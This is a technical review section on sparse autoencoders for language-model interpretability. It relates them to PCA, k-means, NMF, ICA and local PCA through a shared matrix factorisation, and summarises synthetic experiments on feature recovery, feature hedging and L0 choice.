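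The true concepts in real activations are unknown, so researchers have to rely on indirect measures of interpretability. Mencattini and colleagues tested whether such measures follow the predicted trade-off. They compared pairs of autoencoders trained on Gemma activations in which one was at least as good as the other on both sparsity and error, and better on at least one. Under the trade-off, the better autoencoder should be more polysemantic. None of the measures clearly supported this prediction, and scores based on a language model's descriptions of latents contradicted it in 89% of the TopK pairs, where chance would give 50%.

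They conclude that the measures are unreliable. But the theory concerns the best possible autoencoder for each combination of sparsity and error, and trained autoencoders may be far from this optimum. The mismatch could also mean that the trade-off is not the main factor in how interpretable real latents are.

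## Theory: how the same factorisation yields PCA, k-means, NMF, ICA and other methods

### The common factorisation

Sparse coding belongs to a family of methods that approximate a table of data by the product of two matrices. Let the rows of H be n activations, each with d numbers. Let the rows of Z be their codes and the rows of D the m dictionary directions. (In the previous section, the directions were the columns of D.) Every method in the family looks for

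H ≈ ZD

by minimising ‖H − ZD‖², the sum of the squared entries of the difference. The methods differ in the constraints they place on Z and D.

Udell, Horn and colleagues (2014), in *Generalized Low Rank Models*, derived principal component analysis (PCA), k-means clustering, non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) and sparse coding from this problem by changing only the penalties on the two factors. Gribonval, Jenatton and colleagues (2013), in *Sample Complexity of Dictionary Learning and other Matrix Factorizations*, had already treated these methods together to estimate how many training vectors they need. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, describe a sparse autoencoder as the same factorisation, with the constraints that each code has at most k non-zero entries and that an encoder computes it from the activation. Earlier methods for finding concepts in vision models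 also fit this scheme, since they ran k-means, PCA or NMF on the model's activations. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) therefore argues that researchers should see sparse autoencoders as one scalable method among many for dividing up a network's representations.

Without constraints, any invertible matrix G turns a solution Z, D into another solution, ZG and G⁻¹D, as the matrix M did in the previous section. Udell and colleagues note that the new solution is equally good if it leaves the penalties unchanged. For example, a penalty on the squares of the code entries does not change if G is a rotation. Rotating the code (1, 0) by 45° gives about (0.71, 0.71), and the squares still sum to 1. The absolute values sum to 1.41 instead of 1, so an L1 penalty favours the original code.

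A small data set shows what each constraint does. It contains equal numbers of the activations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), which were the dictionary directions in the earlier two-dimensional example. If a separate feature produces each activation, the correct dictionary has three directions and each code has one active entry.

### PCA and linear autoencoders

PCA requires the directions to be perpendicular and of length one, but allows any codes. The first direction accounts for as much of the data's total squared length as a single direction can, the second for as much as possible of the rest, and so on. The directions are the eigenvectors of HᵀH with the largest eigenvalues, and an activation's code consists of its dot products with the directions. Most users subtract the mean activation first, which turns squared length into variance.

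If H contains each activation once and the mean is not subtracted, HᵀH has the rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 1.64). Its eigenvalues are 2 and 1, with corresponding directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). The codes for the three activations are (0.6, 0.8), (0.8, −0.6) and (1, 0).

PCA finds one of the three features here only because the other two are perpendicular and equally common. If (1, 0) occurred twice as often, the first direction would be about (0.89, 0.45), which matches none of the features. Subtracting the mean from the original data would also change the first direction, to about (0.69, −0.73). The second direction, (0.8, −0.6), matches no activation in the data, and reconstructing (0, 1) requires a negative amount of it.

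A linear autoencoder has no nonlinearity. If it has m latents, with m below d, and training succeeds, its directions span the same subspace as the first m PCA directions. Udell and colleagues accordingly describe PCA as the best linear autoencoder. The individual directions can differ from those of PCA, because the decoder can undo any invertible change the encoder makes to the code. PCA removes most of this freedom by using the same directions to encode and decode, so the encoder matrix is the transpose of the decoder matrix, as *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) explains.

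The directions can still be rotated within the subspace. Ridgeway (2016), in *A Survey of Inductive Biases for Factorial Representation-Learning*, sees this as an obstacle to interpretation because one set of components can be replaced by another that is equally valid. Ordering the directions by variance selects one set, unless two variances are equal, but the ordering does not make those directions meaningful.

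The probabilistic view in the previous section also shows that a Gaussian prior cannot single out feature directions. A prior with a sharp peak at zero produced the L1 penalty. Gaussian priors on the codes and the directions instead produce penalties on their squares, which rotations leave unchanged, and the solution is PCA with somewhat reduced strengths.

### k-means and rays

In k-means, each code has a single entry of 1 and zeros everywhere else, so the reconstruction of an activation is one row of D, called a centroid. The usual algorithm assigns each activation to its nearest centroid, moves each centroid to the mean of its assigned activations, and repeats. The first step finds the codes and the second updates the dictionary, as in sparse coding. *Analyzing multimodal probability measures with autoencoders* (2023) shows that k-means is also an autoencoder whose encoder can output only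 the number of a cluster.

With three centroids, k-means reconstructs the three-vector data exactly, but it needs more when activations vary in length. If each of the three directions occurs with lengths 1 and 3, exact reconstruction takes six centroids. With only three, the best solution places one centroid at the mean of the three short activations, one at (3, 0), and one midway between the other two long activations. Its total squared error is about 2.9, compared with 6 for grouping the activations by direction.

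This is a serious limitation if a feature's strength varies from input to input, as the linear representation hypothesis allows. Letting the active entry take any positive value solves the problem. Udell and colleagues describe the resulting model of the data as a union of rays from the origin. Three rays reconstruct the example exactly, whatever the lengths.

### Non-negative factorisations

NMF requires every entry of Z and D to be at least zero, so directions can add to one another but cannot cancel. This makes the components easier to read as parts of a whole.

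With two components, NMF returns the axes (1, 0) and (0, 1) for the three-vector data. The code for the third activation is (0.6, 0.8), so NMF represents it as a mixture of the other two. These axes are the only exact solution, apart from order and scale. Non-negative directions must lie in the quarter-plane between the axes, and their non-negative mixtures can reach both axes only if the dictionary contains the axes themselves. The data satisfy a condition called separability, which requires each component to appear alone in at least one data point. Barez and colleagues cite a 2003 result by Donoho and Stodden that NMF has a unique solution under assumptions of this kind.

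The unique solution can still be wrong. If a third feature produced (0.6, 0.8), two-component NMF has missed it. Allowing a third component does not help, because the axes already reconstruct everything, so the third direction could be anything. Only a preference for sparse codes would make (0.6, 0.8) the best choice.

Activations in the residual stream have negative entries, so standard NMF does not apply to them without preprocessing. Semi-NMF allows any values in D and requires only the codes to be non-negative. The factorisation in the example is then no longer unique. The directions (1, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1) also reconstruct all three activations with non-negative codes, but the code for (1, 0) becomes (4/3, 2/3).

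If one ignores the offset b_dec, a sparse autoencoder with a ReLU encoder is a semi-NMF whose codes must also be sparse and come from the encoder. As in any semi-NMF, the codes are non-negative, while the directions can have entries of either sign. Barez and colleagues note that the 2021 study of transformers by Yun and colleagues used a factorisation close to semi-NMF.

### Independent component analysis

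Independent component analysis (ICA) requires the components of the code to be statistically independent, which means that knowing one component's value reveals nothing about the others. This is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. Suppose exactly one of two components is active at a time, with a value of 1 or −1 at random. Their correlation is zero, yet if one is active, the other must be inactive. The pair therefore meets PCA's requirement that components be uncorrelated but fails ICA's requirement of independence.

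Jointly Gaussian components that are uncorrelated are also independent, so ICA adds nothing to PCA for them. Rotating two independent Gaussian components of equal variance gives two independent Gaussian components with the same joint distribution, so no amount of data can distinguish the original pair from the rotated one. ICA therefore requires that at most one component be Gaussian.

A common ICA procedure first uses PCA to make the components uncorrelated and rescales them to equal variance, which leaves only a rotation to find. It then finds the rotation that makes the components as far from Gaussian as possible, because a mixture of independent quantities is usually closer to Gaussian than the quantities themselves. If the assumptions hold, this recovers the true directions up to order and scale. Sparse features are strongly non-Gaussian, since they are zero most of the time and occasionally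 large, so ICA and sparse coding can find similar directions.

The main difference is that standard ICA finds no more components than there are dimensions, so it could find at most two in the three-vector data. That data also violates ICA's assumption that components are independent, because each of the three features excludes the others. Extensions of ICA allow more components than dimensions, but they require further assumptions, such as a sparse prior, which make them similar to sparse coding.

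### The methods compared

The table sets out the differences. "Order and scale" includes a change of sign where the method allows negative values.

| Method | Constraint | Number of components | How the code is computed | What is unique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Perpendicular directions of length one | At most d | Dot products with the directions | The subspace, if the last variance kept exceeds the next; also each direction up to sign, if all variances differ |
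| k-means | One entry of 1, the rest 0 | Any number up to n | Search for the nearest centroid | The centroids up to order, if one clustering is best |
| NMF | No negative entries in Z or D | Usually fewer than d | Least squares with non-negative entries | Directions up to order and scale, under conditions such as separability |
| Semi-NMF | No negative entries in Z | Any number | Least squares with non-negative entries | Nothing in general |
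| ICA | Independent components, at most one of them Gaussian | Normally at most d | Multiplication by a learned matrix | Directions up to order and scale |
| Sparse coding | Few non-zero entries | Usually more than d | A separate optimisation for each activation | Directions up to order and scale, if codes are sparse and varied enough |
| Sparse autoencoder | Few non-zero entries, computed by an encoder | Usually more than d | One matrix multiplication and a nonlinearity | No general guarantee |

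PCA is the only method in this family with an exact solution by formula. Finding the best k-means or NMF solution is NP-hard, and in practice users run algorithms that may stop at a good solution that isn't the best. Repeated runs can therefore give different results even when the optimum is unique.

PCA and ICA use linear encoding and decoding. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) points out that k-means and NMF are linear only in their decoding. Sparse autoencoders share this property. Fel and colleagues add that the repeated updates of NMF amount to an encoder with many layers, since one update resembles a linear map followed by a ReLU. The usual sparse autoencoder has only one such layer. Its advantage is that researchers can train it on small batches with the same software as any other neural network.

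A sparse autoencoder with three latents can reconstruct the three-vector data exactly, with one latent active per activation, if its dictionary directions and encoder vectors are both the three activations and its encoder is top-1. Each activation then has its largest dot product with its own direction, so the encoder selects the matching latent. This also works for activations with the same directions but other lengths. Among dictionaries that reconstruct the data exactly, the L1 penalty is lowest with this one. With directions of length one, the code entries for an activation of length one must sum to at least 1, and they sum to exactly 1 only if the dictionary contains that activation's own direction. Under two-component NMF, by comparison, the entries for (0.6, 0.8) sum to 1.4.

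This is harder for a ReLU encoder. The third latent must be active for (0.6, 0.8) and inactive for both axes. Because (0.6, 0.8) lies between the axes, a flat boundary through the origin can't separate it from both. A negative bias moves the boundary away from the origin, which makes separation possible if the longest activation is less than 1.4 times the length of the shortest. This example illustrates the flat-boundary assumption that Hindupur and colleagues attribute to ReLU encoders.

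The choice of constraint also affects the components found in real data. *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding* (2009) compared several of these methods on the same images. PCA gave components spread over the whole image. NMF gave localised components for faces but not for small patches of natural scenes. Dictionary learning, with about ten non-zero entries per code, gave localised components for the natural patches as well. The form of the components therefore depends partly on the method, and this may also be true of directions that any of these methods finds in a language model.

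Constraints can also apply to the dictionary instead of the codes. In Fel and colleagues' archetypal sparse autoencoder, every dictionary direction must be a weighted average of actual activations, with non-negative weights that add up to one. They introduced this constraint so that repeated training runs would produce similar dictionaries. *Ablating Archetypes* disputes that the constraint has this effect, and argues that dictionaries can look similar because the runs start from the same decoder.

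### Between k-means and local PCA

Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025), in *SplInterp*, describe more precisely how sparse autoencoders relate to k-means and PCA. Consider all activations for which the same set S of latents is active. Within this region, the nonlinearity does nothing except set the other latents to zero. The reconstruction is therefore an affine function of the activation, which means a linear map plus a constant:

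x̂ = W_dec P_S (W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec

Here the codes are columns, as in the earlier sections, and P_S is the matrix that keeps the entries in S and removes the rest. The bias b_enc absorbs the encoder's subtraction of b_dec. Different sets of active latents give different affine maps, so the whole autoencoder is piecewise affine. It has at most 2^m regions with a ReLU encoder, and with TopK at most as many as there are ways to choose k latents from m.

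k-means also divides the space into regions, but its output is constant within each one. Sparse autoencoders generalise it by allowing the output to vary along the active latents' directions, and by allowing many more regions than there are latents.

The connection is especially close for TopK. Let w_i be the encoder vector of latent i and b_i its bias. A short calculation gives

w_i·x + b_i = ½ ( ‖x‖² − ‖x − w_i‖² + α_i ), where α_i = ‖w_i‖² + 2b_i.

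Since ‖x‖² is the same for all latents, the largest values belong to the latents whose encoder vectors are closest to x, after an adjustment by α_i. If the encoder vectors have the same length and the biases are zero, the adjustment makes no difference. A top-1 encoder then assigns each activation to the nearest encoder vector, as k-means assigns it to the nearest centroid. In the three-vector example, the two methods divide the plane into the same three regions. However, for the activation (3, 0), k-means with centroids of length one would return (1, 0), while the sparse autoencoder returns (3, 0).

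If one could choose any affine map in each region, the most accurate choice would be local PCA. It starts from the mean of the activations in the region and adds the directions along which they vary most. Budd and colleagues also show that, with a penalty of λ for each active entry, a direction is worth including if the variance along it within the region is greater than λ. The number of active entries therefore adapts to how many dimensions the data occupy locally.

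A sparse autoencoder's maps are more constrained than those of local PCA because all regions share one dictionary. Budd and colleagues describe this as giving up accuracy for interpretability. In local PCA, the first code entry in one region is unrelated to the first entry in another, so a latent would have no consistent meaning across inputs. They tested the predicted order of errors on 100 points from three clusters in a plane. TopK autoencoders consistently had lower error than k-means and higher error than k-means with one local PCA direction per cluster.

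This comparison ignores the number of parameters. A sparse autoencoder with 100 latents, two of them active at a time, can have up to 4,950 regions, one for each pair of latents. Its decoder stores only 100 directions and one offset. Local PCA with two directions and an offset for each of those 4,950 regions would store 14,850 vectors. Local PCA is more accurate on the same regions, but may not be more accurate with the same number of parameters.

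Separating the regions from the maps also suggests a training method. If the encoder is fixed, finding the best decoder is an ordinary least-squares problem with an exact solution. Budd and colleagues alternated between adjusting the encoder by gradient descent and solving for the decoder. With ReLU encoders on activations from Gemma-2-2B, this gave codes about 15% sparser than standard training did, and lower test error, especially when data were scarce. With TopK encoders it did worse than standard training and became unstable when k was small.

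Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, fitted a local model, a mixture of factor analysers, to language model activations. It describes each region by a centroid and ten directions of variation around it. Factor analysis resembles PCA but explicitly models the noise in each coordinate. An activation can belong partly to several regions, with weights that sum to one. The result is still a factorisation H ≈ ZD, in which the active code entries come in blocks of eleven, one for a region's centroid and ten for its local directions.

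Shafran and colleagues trained such models on 100 million activations each from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with up to 32,000 regions. Some regions were narrow, such as one centred on the token "National", where the local directions distinguished the word's different contexts. Others covered a broad topic such as films, with local directions for different genres. Gemma's regions tended to be narrow and tied to particular tokens, while most of Llama's were broad. Rotating the ten directions within a region leaves the fit unchanged, as in PCA, so the researchers treat the local subspace as the meaningful unit instead of any single direction.

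### Autoencoders with other purposes

Many autoencoders serve purposes other than finding a dictionary of features. A bottleneck autoencoder compresses the input into fewer latents than the input has dimensions. Its encoder and decoder often have several nonlinear layers each, so it can capture curved structure that PCA would miss. A denoising autoencoder learns to restore an input from a damaged copy, for example one with added noise or with some entries set to zero. Reproducing the damaged copy would not give a low loss, so the network has to learn which values tend to occur together. Neither kind of training favours latents that are active one at a time or easy to name.

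A variational autoencoder (VAE) replaces the single code with a probability distribution over codes. For each input, the encoder outputs a mean μ_i and a standard deviation s_i for every latent. The program draws a random code from these distributions, and the decoder reconstructs the input from it. The loss is the reconstruction error plus a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a fixed prior. If the prior is a standard Gaussian for each latent, this penalty is

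KL = ½ Σ ( μ_i² + s_i² − 1 − ln s_i² ).

A latent with μ = 0 and s = 1 has a penalty of zero but carries no information about the input. A latent with μ = 2 and s = 0.1 carries a fairly precise value and has a penalty of about 3.8. The penalty therefore limits how much information the code carries. In a sparse autoencoder's code, most latents are inactive for any one input but active for some others. The penalty doesn't produce this kind of sparsity, and training may instead leave a latent uninformative for every input.

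Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that, without further assumptions, VAEs cannot learn to disentangle data, which means having one latent for each underlying factor, such as an object's colour or position. Researchers had hoped that the KL penalty would lead VAEs to do this. However, one can transform any set of independent latents so that each new latent depends on all the old ones but the joint distribution stays the same. For standard Gaussian latents, a suitable rotation does this. A decoder that first reverses the transformation then generates the same data, so one cannot tell from the data alone which set of latents is right.

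The theorem allows decoders of any form. Sparse autoencoders avoid it by assuming that the decoder is linear and the codes are sparse, but the result is correct only if these assumptions hold for the host model. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) studies a related autoencoder that reconstructs the difference between the activations for two texts, with a code that represents the concepts that changed. The paper proves that the method recovers these changes up to order and scale when the code is constrained to be sparse, but otherwise only up to an invertible linear map, so every latent could be a mixture of concepts.

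The proof has strict conditions. For any two concepts, some pairs of texts must differ in the first but not the second. The constraint must be set to the true average number of concepts that differ between paired texts, which nobody knows for real text. The number of concepts that vary across the data can't exceed the number of dimensions. This last condition excludes superposition among the varying concepts, so the result does not extend to the large dictionaries that researchers usually train.

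### Linear probes and transcoders

A linear probe is trained on labelled activations. To test whether activations contain information about a property, such as whether a sentence is in French, a researcher collects activations from examples with and without the property, then trains a vector w and a bias b so that w·x + b is positive when activation x comes from an example with the property. Each probe gives one direction for one property. Researchers don't have to choose a dictionary size or sparsity penalty, but they can't use a probe to discover properties that nobody has labelled.

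A probe and a ReLU latent both divide the space with a flat boundary. In the three-vector data, the probe w = (1, 1) with a threshold of 1.2 identifies the third activation, whose dot product with w is 1.4, compared with 1 for the other two. Like the ReLU latent, the probe fails if the activations' lengths vary too much. Its vector also differs from the feature's own direction, (0.6, 0.8). A probe is trained only to distinguish activations that contain the feature from those that don't, so its vector corresponds to a latent's encoder vector and not to its dictionary direction.

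Transcoders look almost exactly like sparse autoencoders but have a different target. The encoder reads the input of a component, usually an MLP, and the decoder predicts that component's output:

L = ‖MLP(x) − x̂‖² + λ Σ |z_i|

If Y is the matrix of MLP outputs, a transcoder approximates Y as ZD, with the codes Z computed from the MLP's inputs H. Its latents therefore describe the MLP's computation. A latent's encoder vector shows what the MLP responds to, and its dictionary direction shows what the MLP adds to the residual stream. If an activation contains information about a text's language that the MLP ignores, a sparse autoencoder trained on the MLP's input may need a latent for the language, but a transcoder does not.

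A cross-layer transcoder extends this to the whole model. Each latent reads from one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Barez and colleagues calculate that a model with L layers needs L encoders and L(L + 1)/2 decoders. For Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers and 2,304 dimensions, a cross-layer transcoder with 32 latents per dimension at each layer would have about 64 billion parameters, roughly 25 times as many as the model.

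Crosscoders, by contrast, decompose activations. They compute one shared code from the activations of several layers and reconstruct each layer's activations with a separate decoder. This is again the factorisation H ≈ ZD, with each row of H containing the activations from all the layers side by side. A single latent can therefore represent a feature that persists across layers.

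## Experiments on synthetic data with known features

Researchers do not know which features a language model represents, so they cannot check the sparse codes of its activations against the true features. They therefore also train sparse autoencoders on synthetic activations built from features they choose. They can then compare the learned dictionary with the true feature directions, and each activation's code with the true strengths of its features.

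### Generating the data and measuring recovery

A typical generator starts with N random feature directions in d dimensions, with N greater than d to produce superposition. For each artificial activation, it picks k features, draws a strength for each, and sums their directions weighted by those strengths. The autoencoder receives only the result, x = Ds, where D is the true dictionary and s is the true code.

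The usual score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). To score codes, one computes the correlation between each latent's values and each feature's strengths over many inputs, then pairs latents with features one to one to maximize the total absolute correlation. The MCC is the average absolute correlation over these pairs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses a version that scores the dictionary by replacing the correlations with cosine similarities between latent and feature directions. The two scores can differ because an encoder may activate the wrong latents even when the dictionary is good.

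Intermediate scores are ambiguous. A dictionary MCC of 0.7 could mean that 70% of the latents match features exactly and the rest match none, or that every latent is an equal mixture of two perpendicular features, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each. The score expected by chance also depends on the number of directions and dimensions. A rough calculation suggests that two unrelated sets of 16 random directions in 8 dimensions would have an MCC of about 0.6, because some of the many pairs in such a small space will be similar. In hundreds of dimensions, the chance score is much lower.

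### Stronger encoders on a small problem

O'Neill and colleagues followed their proof that a one-pass encoder cannot recover every sparse code with experiments on 16 features in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time. Any eight directions of a random dictionary this size are linearly independent, so its spark is 9 and the activations uniquely determine a code with three active features. The feature strengths came from a standard normal distribution, so about half were negative. A ReLU encoder cannot output negative values, which may be one reason scores stayed well below 1.

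The researchers compared the usual encoder with an MLP encoder, which has an extra hidden layer. They also tested sparse coding, and inference-time optimisation on a trained autoencoder's dictionary. They ran the comparison in three settings to separate errors in the code from errors in the dictionary.

When the true codes were available for training, the encoders learned to predict them directly, without using the dictionary. An MLP with 1,024 hidden units reached an MCC about 0.1 higher than the usual encoder. Wider MLPs did better, and all of them overtook the usual encoder after about the same total computation. The gap in MCC was slightly larger in a test with 1,000 features, 20 of them active, in 200 dimensions.

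When the true dictionary was available but the codes were not, MLP encoders scored nearly 10% higher than the usual encoder, and inference-time optimisation scored highest. This comparison is less controlled because, according to the losses in the paper, the encoders minimised only reconstruction error, while the optimisation also had an L1 penalty that favours sparse codes.

In the third setting, neither the codes nor the dictionary was available, as is the case when researchers study a language model. The usual encoder and inference-time optimisation recovered the codes about equally well, and the MLP encoder did slightly better. Sparse coding scored over 10% higher than all three. On recovering the dictionary, sparse coding and the MLP-based autoencoder both scored about 10% higher than the usual autoencoder.

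O'Neill and colleagues then varied the numbers of features, dimensions and active features. Sparse coding outperformed the sparse autoencoder in almost every setting, with the largest lead where compressed sensing theory predicts that recovery is possible. The MLP's advantage mostly disappeared, although it did slightly better with more dimensions. The size of sparse coding's lead also depends on the implementation. A classical solver outperformed their simple gradient-based version, which left tiny non-zero values in the code, so its L0 depended on the cutoff below which they counted values as zero.

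### The follow-up on GPT-2

O'Neill and colleagues tested whether stronger encoders give less interpretable latents by training three dictionaries of 16,896 directions on activations from layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, using 406 million tokens. One dictionary had the usual encoder, one had an MLP encoder, and the third used a sparse coding method called the locally competitive algorithm, with 100 inference steps per batch.

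GPT-4o wrote descriptions of 500 random latents from each dictionary, based on the ten tokens that activated each latent most strongly and the output tokens that the latent's direction promotes. A second copy of GPT-4o used each description to predict which other examples would activate the latent, and the researchers scored these predictions by F1.

| | Usual encoder | MLP encoder | Sparse coding |
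|---|---|---|---|
| Median explanation score (F1) | About 0.6 | 0.83 | About 0.6 |
| Normalised squared error | 0.061 | 0.055 | 0.070 |
| Mean L0 | 35.7 | 31.1 | About 18.6, ignoring values below 0.00001 |
| Dead latents | 11% | 22% | None |

The MLP encoder gave lower error, sparser codes and more interpretable latents than the usual encoder. But it had twice as many dead latents, which left it with about 13,200 working latents, compared with about 15,000 for the usual encoder.

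The judge received at least five examples that activated the latent and five that did not. With equal numbers of each, marking every example as activating would give an F1 of 0.67, so descriptions with a typical score of 0.6 were of little use.

These results are evidence against the claim that only a weak encoder gives readable latents, but they don't address Bricken and colleagues' concern that a strong encoder may extract features that the host model cannot recover. The descriptions also covered only the strongest activations, and O'Neill and colleagues say they did not tune the sparse coding method for this scale.

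### New combinations of known features

In the tests above, features occurred together in the same way during training and testing, but Barin-Pacela and colleagues withheld certain combinations from training. Whenever feature 1 was active in training, the other active features came from the first half of the list. In the test on new combinations, feature 1 was always active and the other active features came from the second half. A classifier used the code to predict whether the strength of feature 1, which could range from 0 to 1, was above 0.5. If an autoencoder has learned one latent for feature 1 together with the features that usually occur with it, this classifier will do well on familiar combinations and badly on new ones.

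To find an upper bound, the researchers gave the true dictionary to FISTA, the fast sparse inference algorithm described earlier. They varied the number of features from 50 to 10,000, with ten active at a time. This oracle had an MCC of at least 0.95 on familiar combinations and at least 0.83 on new ones, where its classifier was about 97% accurate. The problem is therefore solvable at every size they tried, given the right dictionary. The lower MCC on new combinations cannot be due to outdated training, since the oracle has none. It may come from the test set, in which the other features from the first half of the list are never active and so have no meaningful correlation with any latent.

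The sparse autoencoders did much worse. To find out why, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each trained dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. For most types of encoder this made little difference, and the MCC stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4. Classical dictionary learning, which alternates between FISTA and dictionary updates, reached about 0.75 to 0.95. The sparse autoencoders' dictionary vectors had the right lengths but the wrong directions, which no inference method can correct. The researchers concluded that the dictionary limits sparse autoencoders more than the encoder does.

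More training data did not help the sparse autoencoders. With 100 features in 47 dimensions, classical dictionary learning improved from an MCC of about 0.5 with 100 training vectors to 0.98 with 1,000. TopK and ReLU autoencoders levelled off at 0.35 to 0.45 even with 100,000 vectors, and JumpReLU autoencoders fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1 as the training set grew.

Classical dictionary learning also failed as the number of features grew. Up to 500 features, its codes gave 92% accuracy on new combinations, compared with 83% for a linear probe on the activations. At 10,000 features, its MCC was only about 0.3. But the experiments that varied the number of features used only 5,000 training vectors with ten active features each, so each of the 10,000 features appeared in about five vectors. The failure at this size may therefore be due to a lack of data. The researchers varied the amount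 of data only in experiments with 100 features.

### A check on real activations

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tested classical dictionary learning on two language models. They trained classifiers on the codes to perform eight text-classification tasks, such as identifying a news topic or a programming language. On Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 latents, classical dictionary learning averaged 95.8% accuracy, against 94.6% for a TopK autoencoder and 95.6% for the raw activations. It beat the TopK autoencoder on all eight tasks and the raw activations on six. On Pythia-70M, with 2,048 latents, it averaged 92.4%, while the sparse autoencoder and the raw activations both averaged 92.2%.

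Classical dictionary learning can be practical at the size of a small sparse autoencoder, although it was slow. In the synthetic tests, it took about as long as a sparse autoencoder up to 1,000 latents, but up to 6,000 seconds with more. It consistently outperformed the TopK autoencoder on Gemma, while the other differences were small. The classifiers could combine all latents, so high accuracy shows that a code preserves the relevant information but not that any single latent matches a feature. The tasks also did not withhold any combinations, because no public benchmark does so for natural text.

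### Encoder or dictionary?

The two studies seem to disagree about what is wrong with sparse autoencoders, but some of the disagreement comes from how the researchers set them up. When O'Neill and colleagues supplied the true codes or the true dictionary, a bad dictionary could not have caused any error. When the autoencoder had to learn both, optimising the codes using its learned dictionary recovered them no better than its encoder did. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found the same on larger problems.

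Their own results include a case where the encoder is the weaker part. In tests with 100 features, the TopK autoencoder's directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, and FISTA reached an MCC of about 0.87 on new combinations of features when it used those directions. The TopK encoder's codes had an MCC of only 0.35 to 0.45, and only about half of the latents it activated were correct.

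A weak sparsity penalty may partly explain why the ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders learned poor dictionaries. In the tests with 100 features, they activated about 90% of their latents, although only ten features were active. The penalty coefficient in training was 0.0001, a thousandth of the value used for FISTA. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tried many values for FISTA and found that the gap to the oracle remained, but tuning FISTA cannot fix a dictionary trained with too little sparsity. A TopK autoencoder sets its sparsity directly, which may be why it learned good directions at this size. It lost this advantage at 5,000 features, where only about 3% of the latents it activated were correct.

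The studies don't settle whether training with a better encoder would lead to a better dictionary. O'Neill and colleagues obtained better dictionaries with MLP encoders, which suggests that it would. However, when Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a hidden layer of 256 units to an encoder in an example with three features, it recovered familiar combinations almost perfectly but assigned the new combination entirely to familiar ones. A stronger encoder may therefore improve the dictionary without helping on new combinations. Neither study trained MLP encoders on hundreds of features with some combinations withheld, which would be a more direct test.

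### Correlated features and hedging

Both studies chose features largely at random, but the features of real text are often correlated. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) examined how correlated features affect an autoencoder with too few latents. Its simplest case has two perpendicular features of strength 1 and an autoencoder with a single latent. Ideally, the latent would represent one feature and ignore the other.

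Suppose that feature 1 is present in 25% of inputs, and that feature 2 occurs only with feature 1, in a fifth of those cases. Then 20% of inputs are f₁, 5% are f₁ + f₂, and the rest are zero. Leave out the offset and let the encoder vector equal the latent's direction w, of length one. The average reconstruction error is then

0.20 (1 − (w·f₁)²) + 0.05 (2 − (w·(f₁ + f₂))²).

The error is 0.050 when w = f₁. It is lowest, at about 0.038, when w contains 0.24 units of f₂ for every unit of f₁. Chanin and colleagues found almost this mixture in a trained autoencoder, where the feature 2 component was about a quarter the size of the feature 1 component. They call this effect feature hedging.

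A stronger sparsity penalty does not prevent hedging here, because feature 2 never occurs alone and so never activates the latent by itself. When feature 2 sometimes occurred without feature 1, but more often with it, a strong enough penalty prevented hedging. When the features tended to exclude each other, the latent contained a negative amount of feature 2, and the penalty again made no difference. With independent features, the latent was correct, but the decoder's offset included feature 2 at its average strength. Autoencoders with two latents learned both features correctly when the features were positively or negatively correlated.

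The mechanism resembles the one in Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello's theoretical example of merged concepts. In that example, a latent could only add whole concepts, but real directions can contain a small amount of another feature, so even a weak correlation between features can favor mixing them.

Hedging differs from feature absorption, in which a specific latent takes over part of a general latent's role. For example, a latent for American cities may not activate on Detroit because Detroit has its own latent. The sparsity penalty causes absorption, which gets worse with more latents. Making the autoencoder smaller reduces absorption but increases hedging, which results from the reconstruction error.

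Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in Gemma-2-2B by adding 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and continuing the training. If the original latents' directions contained parts of features that now have their own latents, those parts should disappear. They measured how far the original directions moved along the new ones and subtracted the movement along random directions. They also trained an unmodified copy for equally long to rule out the effect of additional training alone. The movement was greatest in autoencoders with 4,096 latents or fewer, but was still above the random level with 65,536. This fits the hedging account, but because the model's true features are unknown, the experiment cannot show that the original directions became more correct.

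### Choosing the wrong L0

An autoencoder can have enough latents but be allowed to use too few at a time. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested this with BatchTopK encoders, which keep the largest values across a whole batch. This fixes the average number of active latents per input, called L0, but lets the number vary between inputs. They first used five features with two active on average, and started the autoencoder from the correct dictionary. With an L0 of 2, the latents matched the features. With an L0 of 1.8, training moved away from the correct solution, and each latent picked up components of the features correlated with its own, with the same sign as the correlation.

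A larger test used 50 perpendicular, correlated features in 100 dimensions, with 11 features active on average. An autoencoder with an L0 of 11 recovered all the features. With an L0 of 18 it still learned many of them, but with an L0 of 5 every latent was a mixture of features. The mixtures had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary at the same L0. When an autoencoder can use only five latents to represent eleven features, it lowers its error by having each latent also represent part of the features that are usually active with it.

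Researchers often judge sparse autoencoders by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the lowest error at each L0. Judged this way, a wrong dictionary would look better than the true one in this test whenever the L0 is below the true value. Correcting the L0 late in training did not fully help. Autoencoders that started with an L0 of 20 and moved gradually to 11 learned the right features, but those that started at 2 kept many wrong ones.

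The true L0 of a language model's features is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating it from the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of dictionary directions. Latents that mix features share components, so this average should be lowest at the correct L0, as it was in the test with 50 features. On Gemma-2-2B, sparse probing also worked best at the L0 this method selected, and they conclude that most sparse autoencoders in common use have too low an L0. This conclusion needs some caution because the method works most clearly when the true directions are perpendicular, and related features in a language model may have similar directions.

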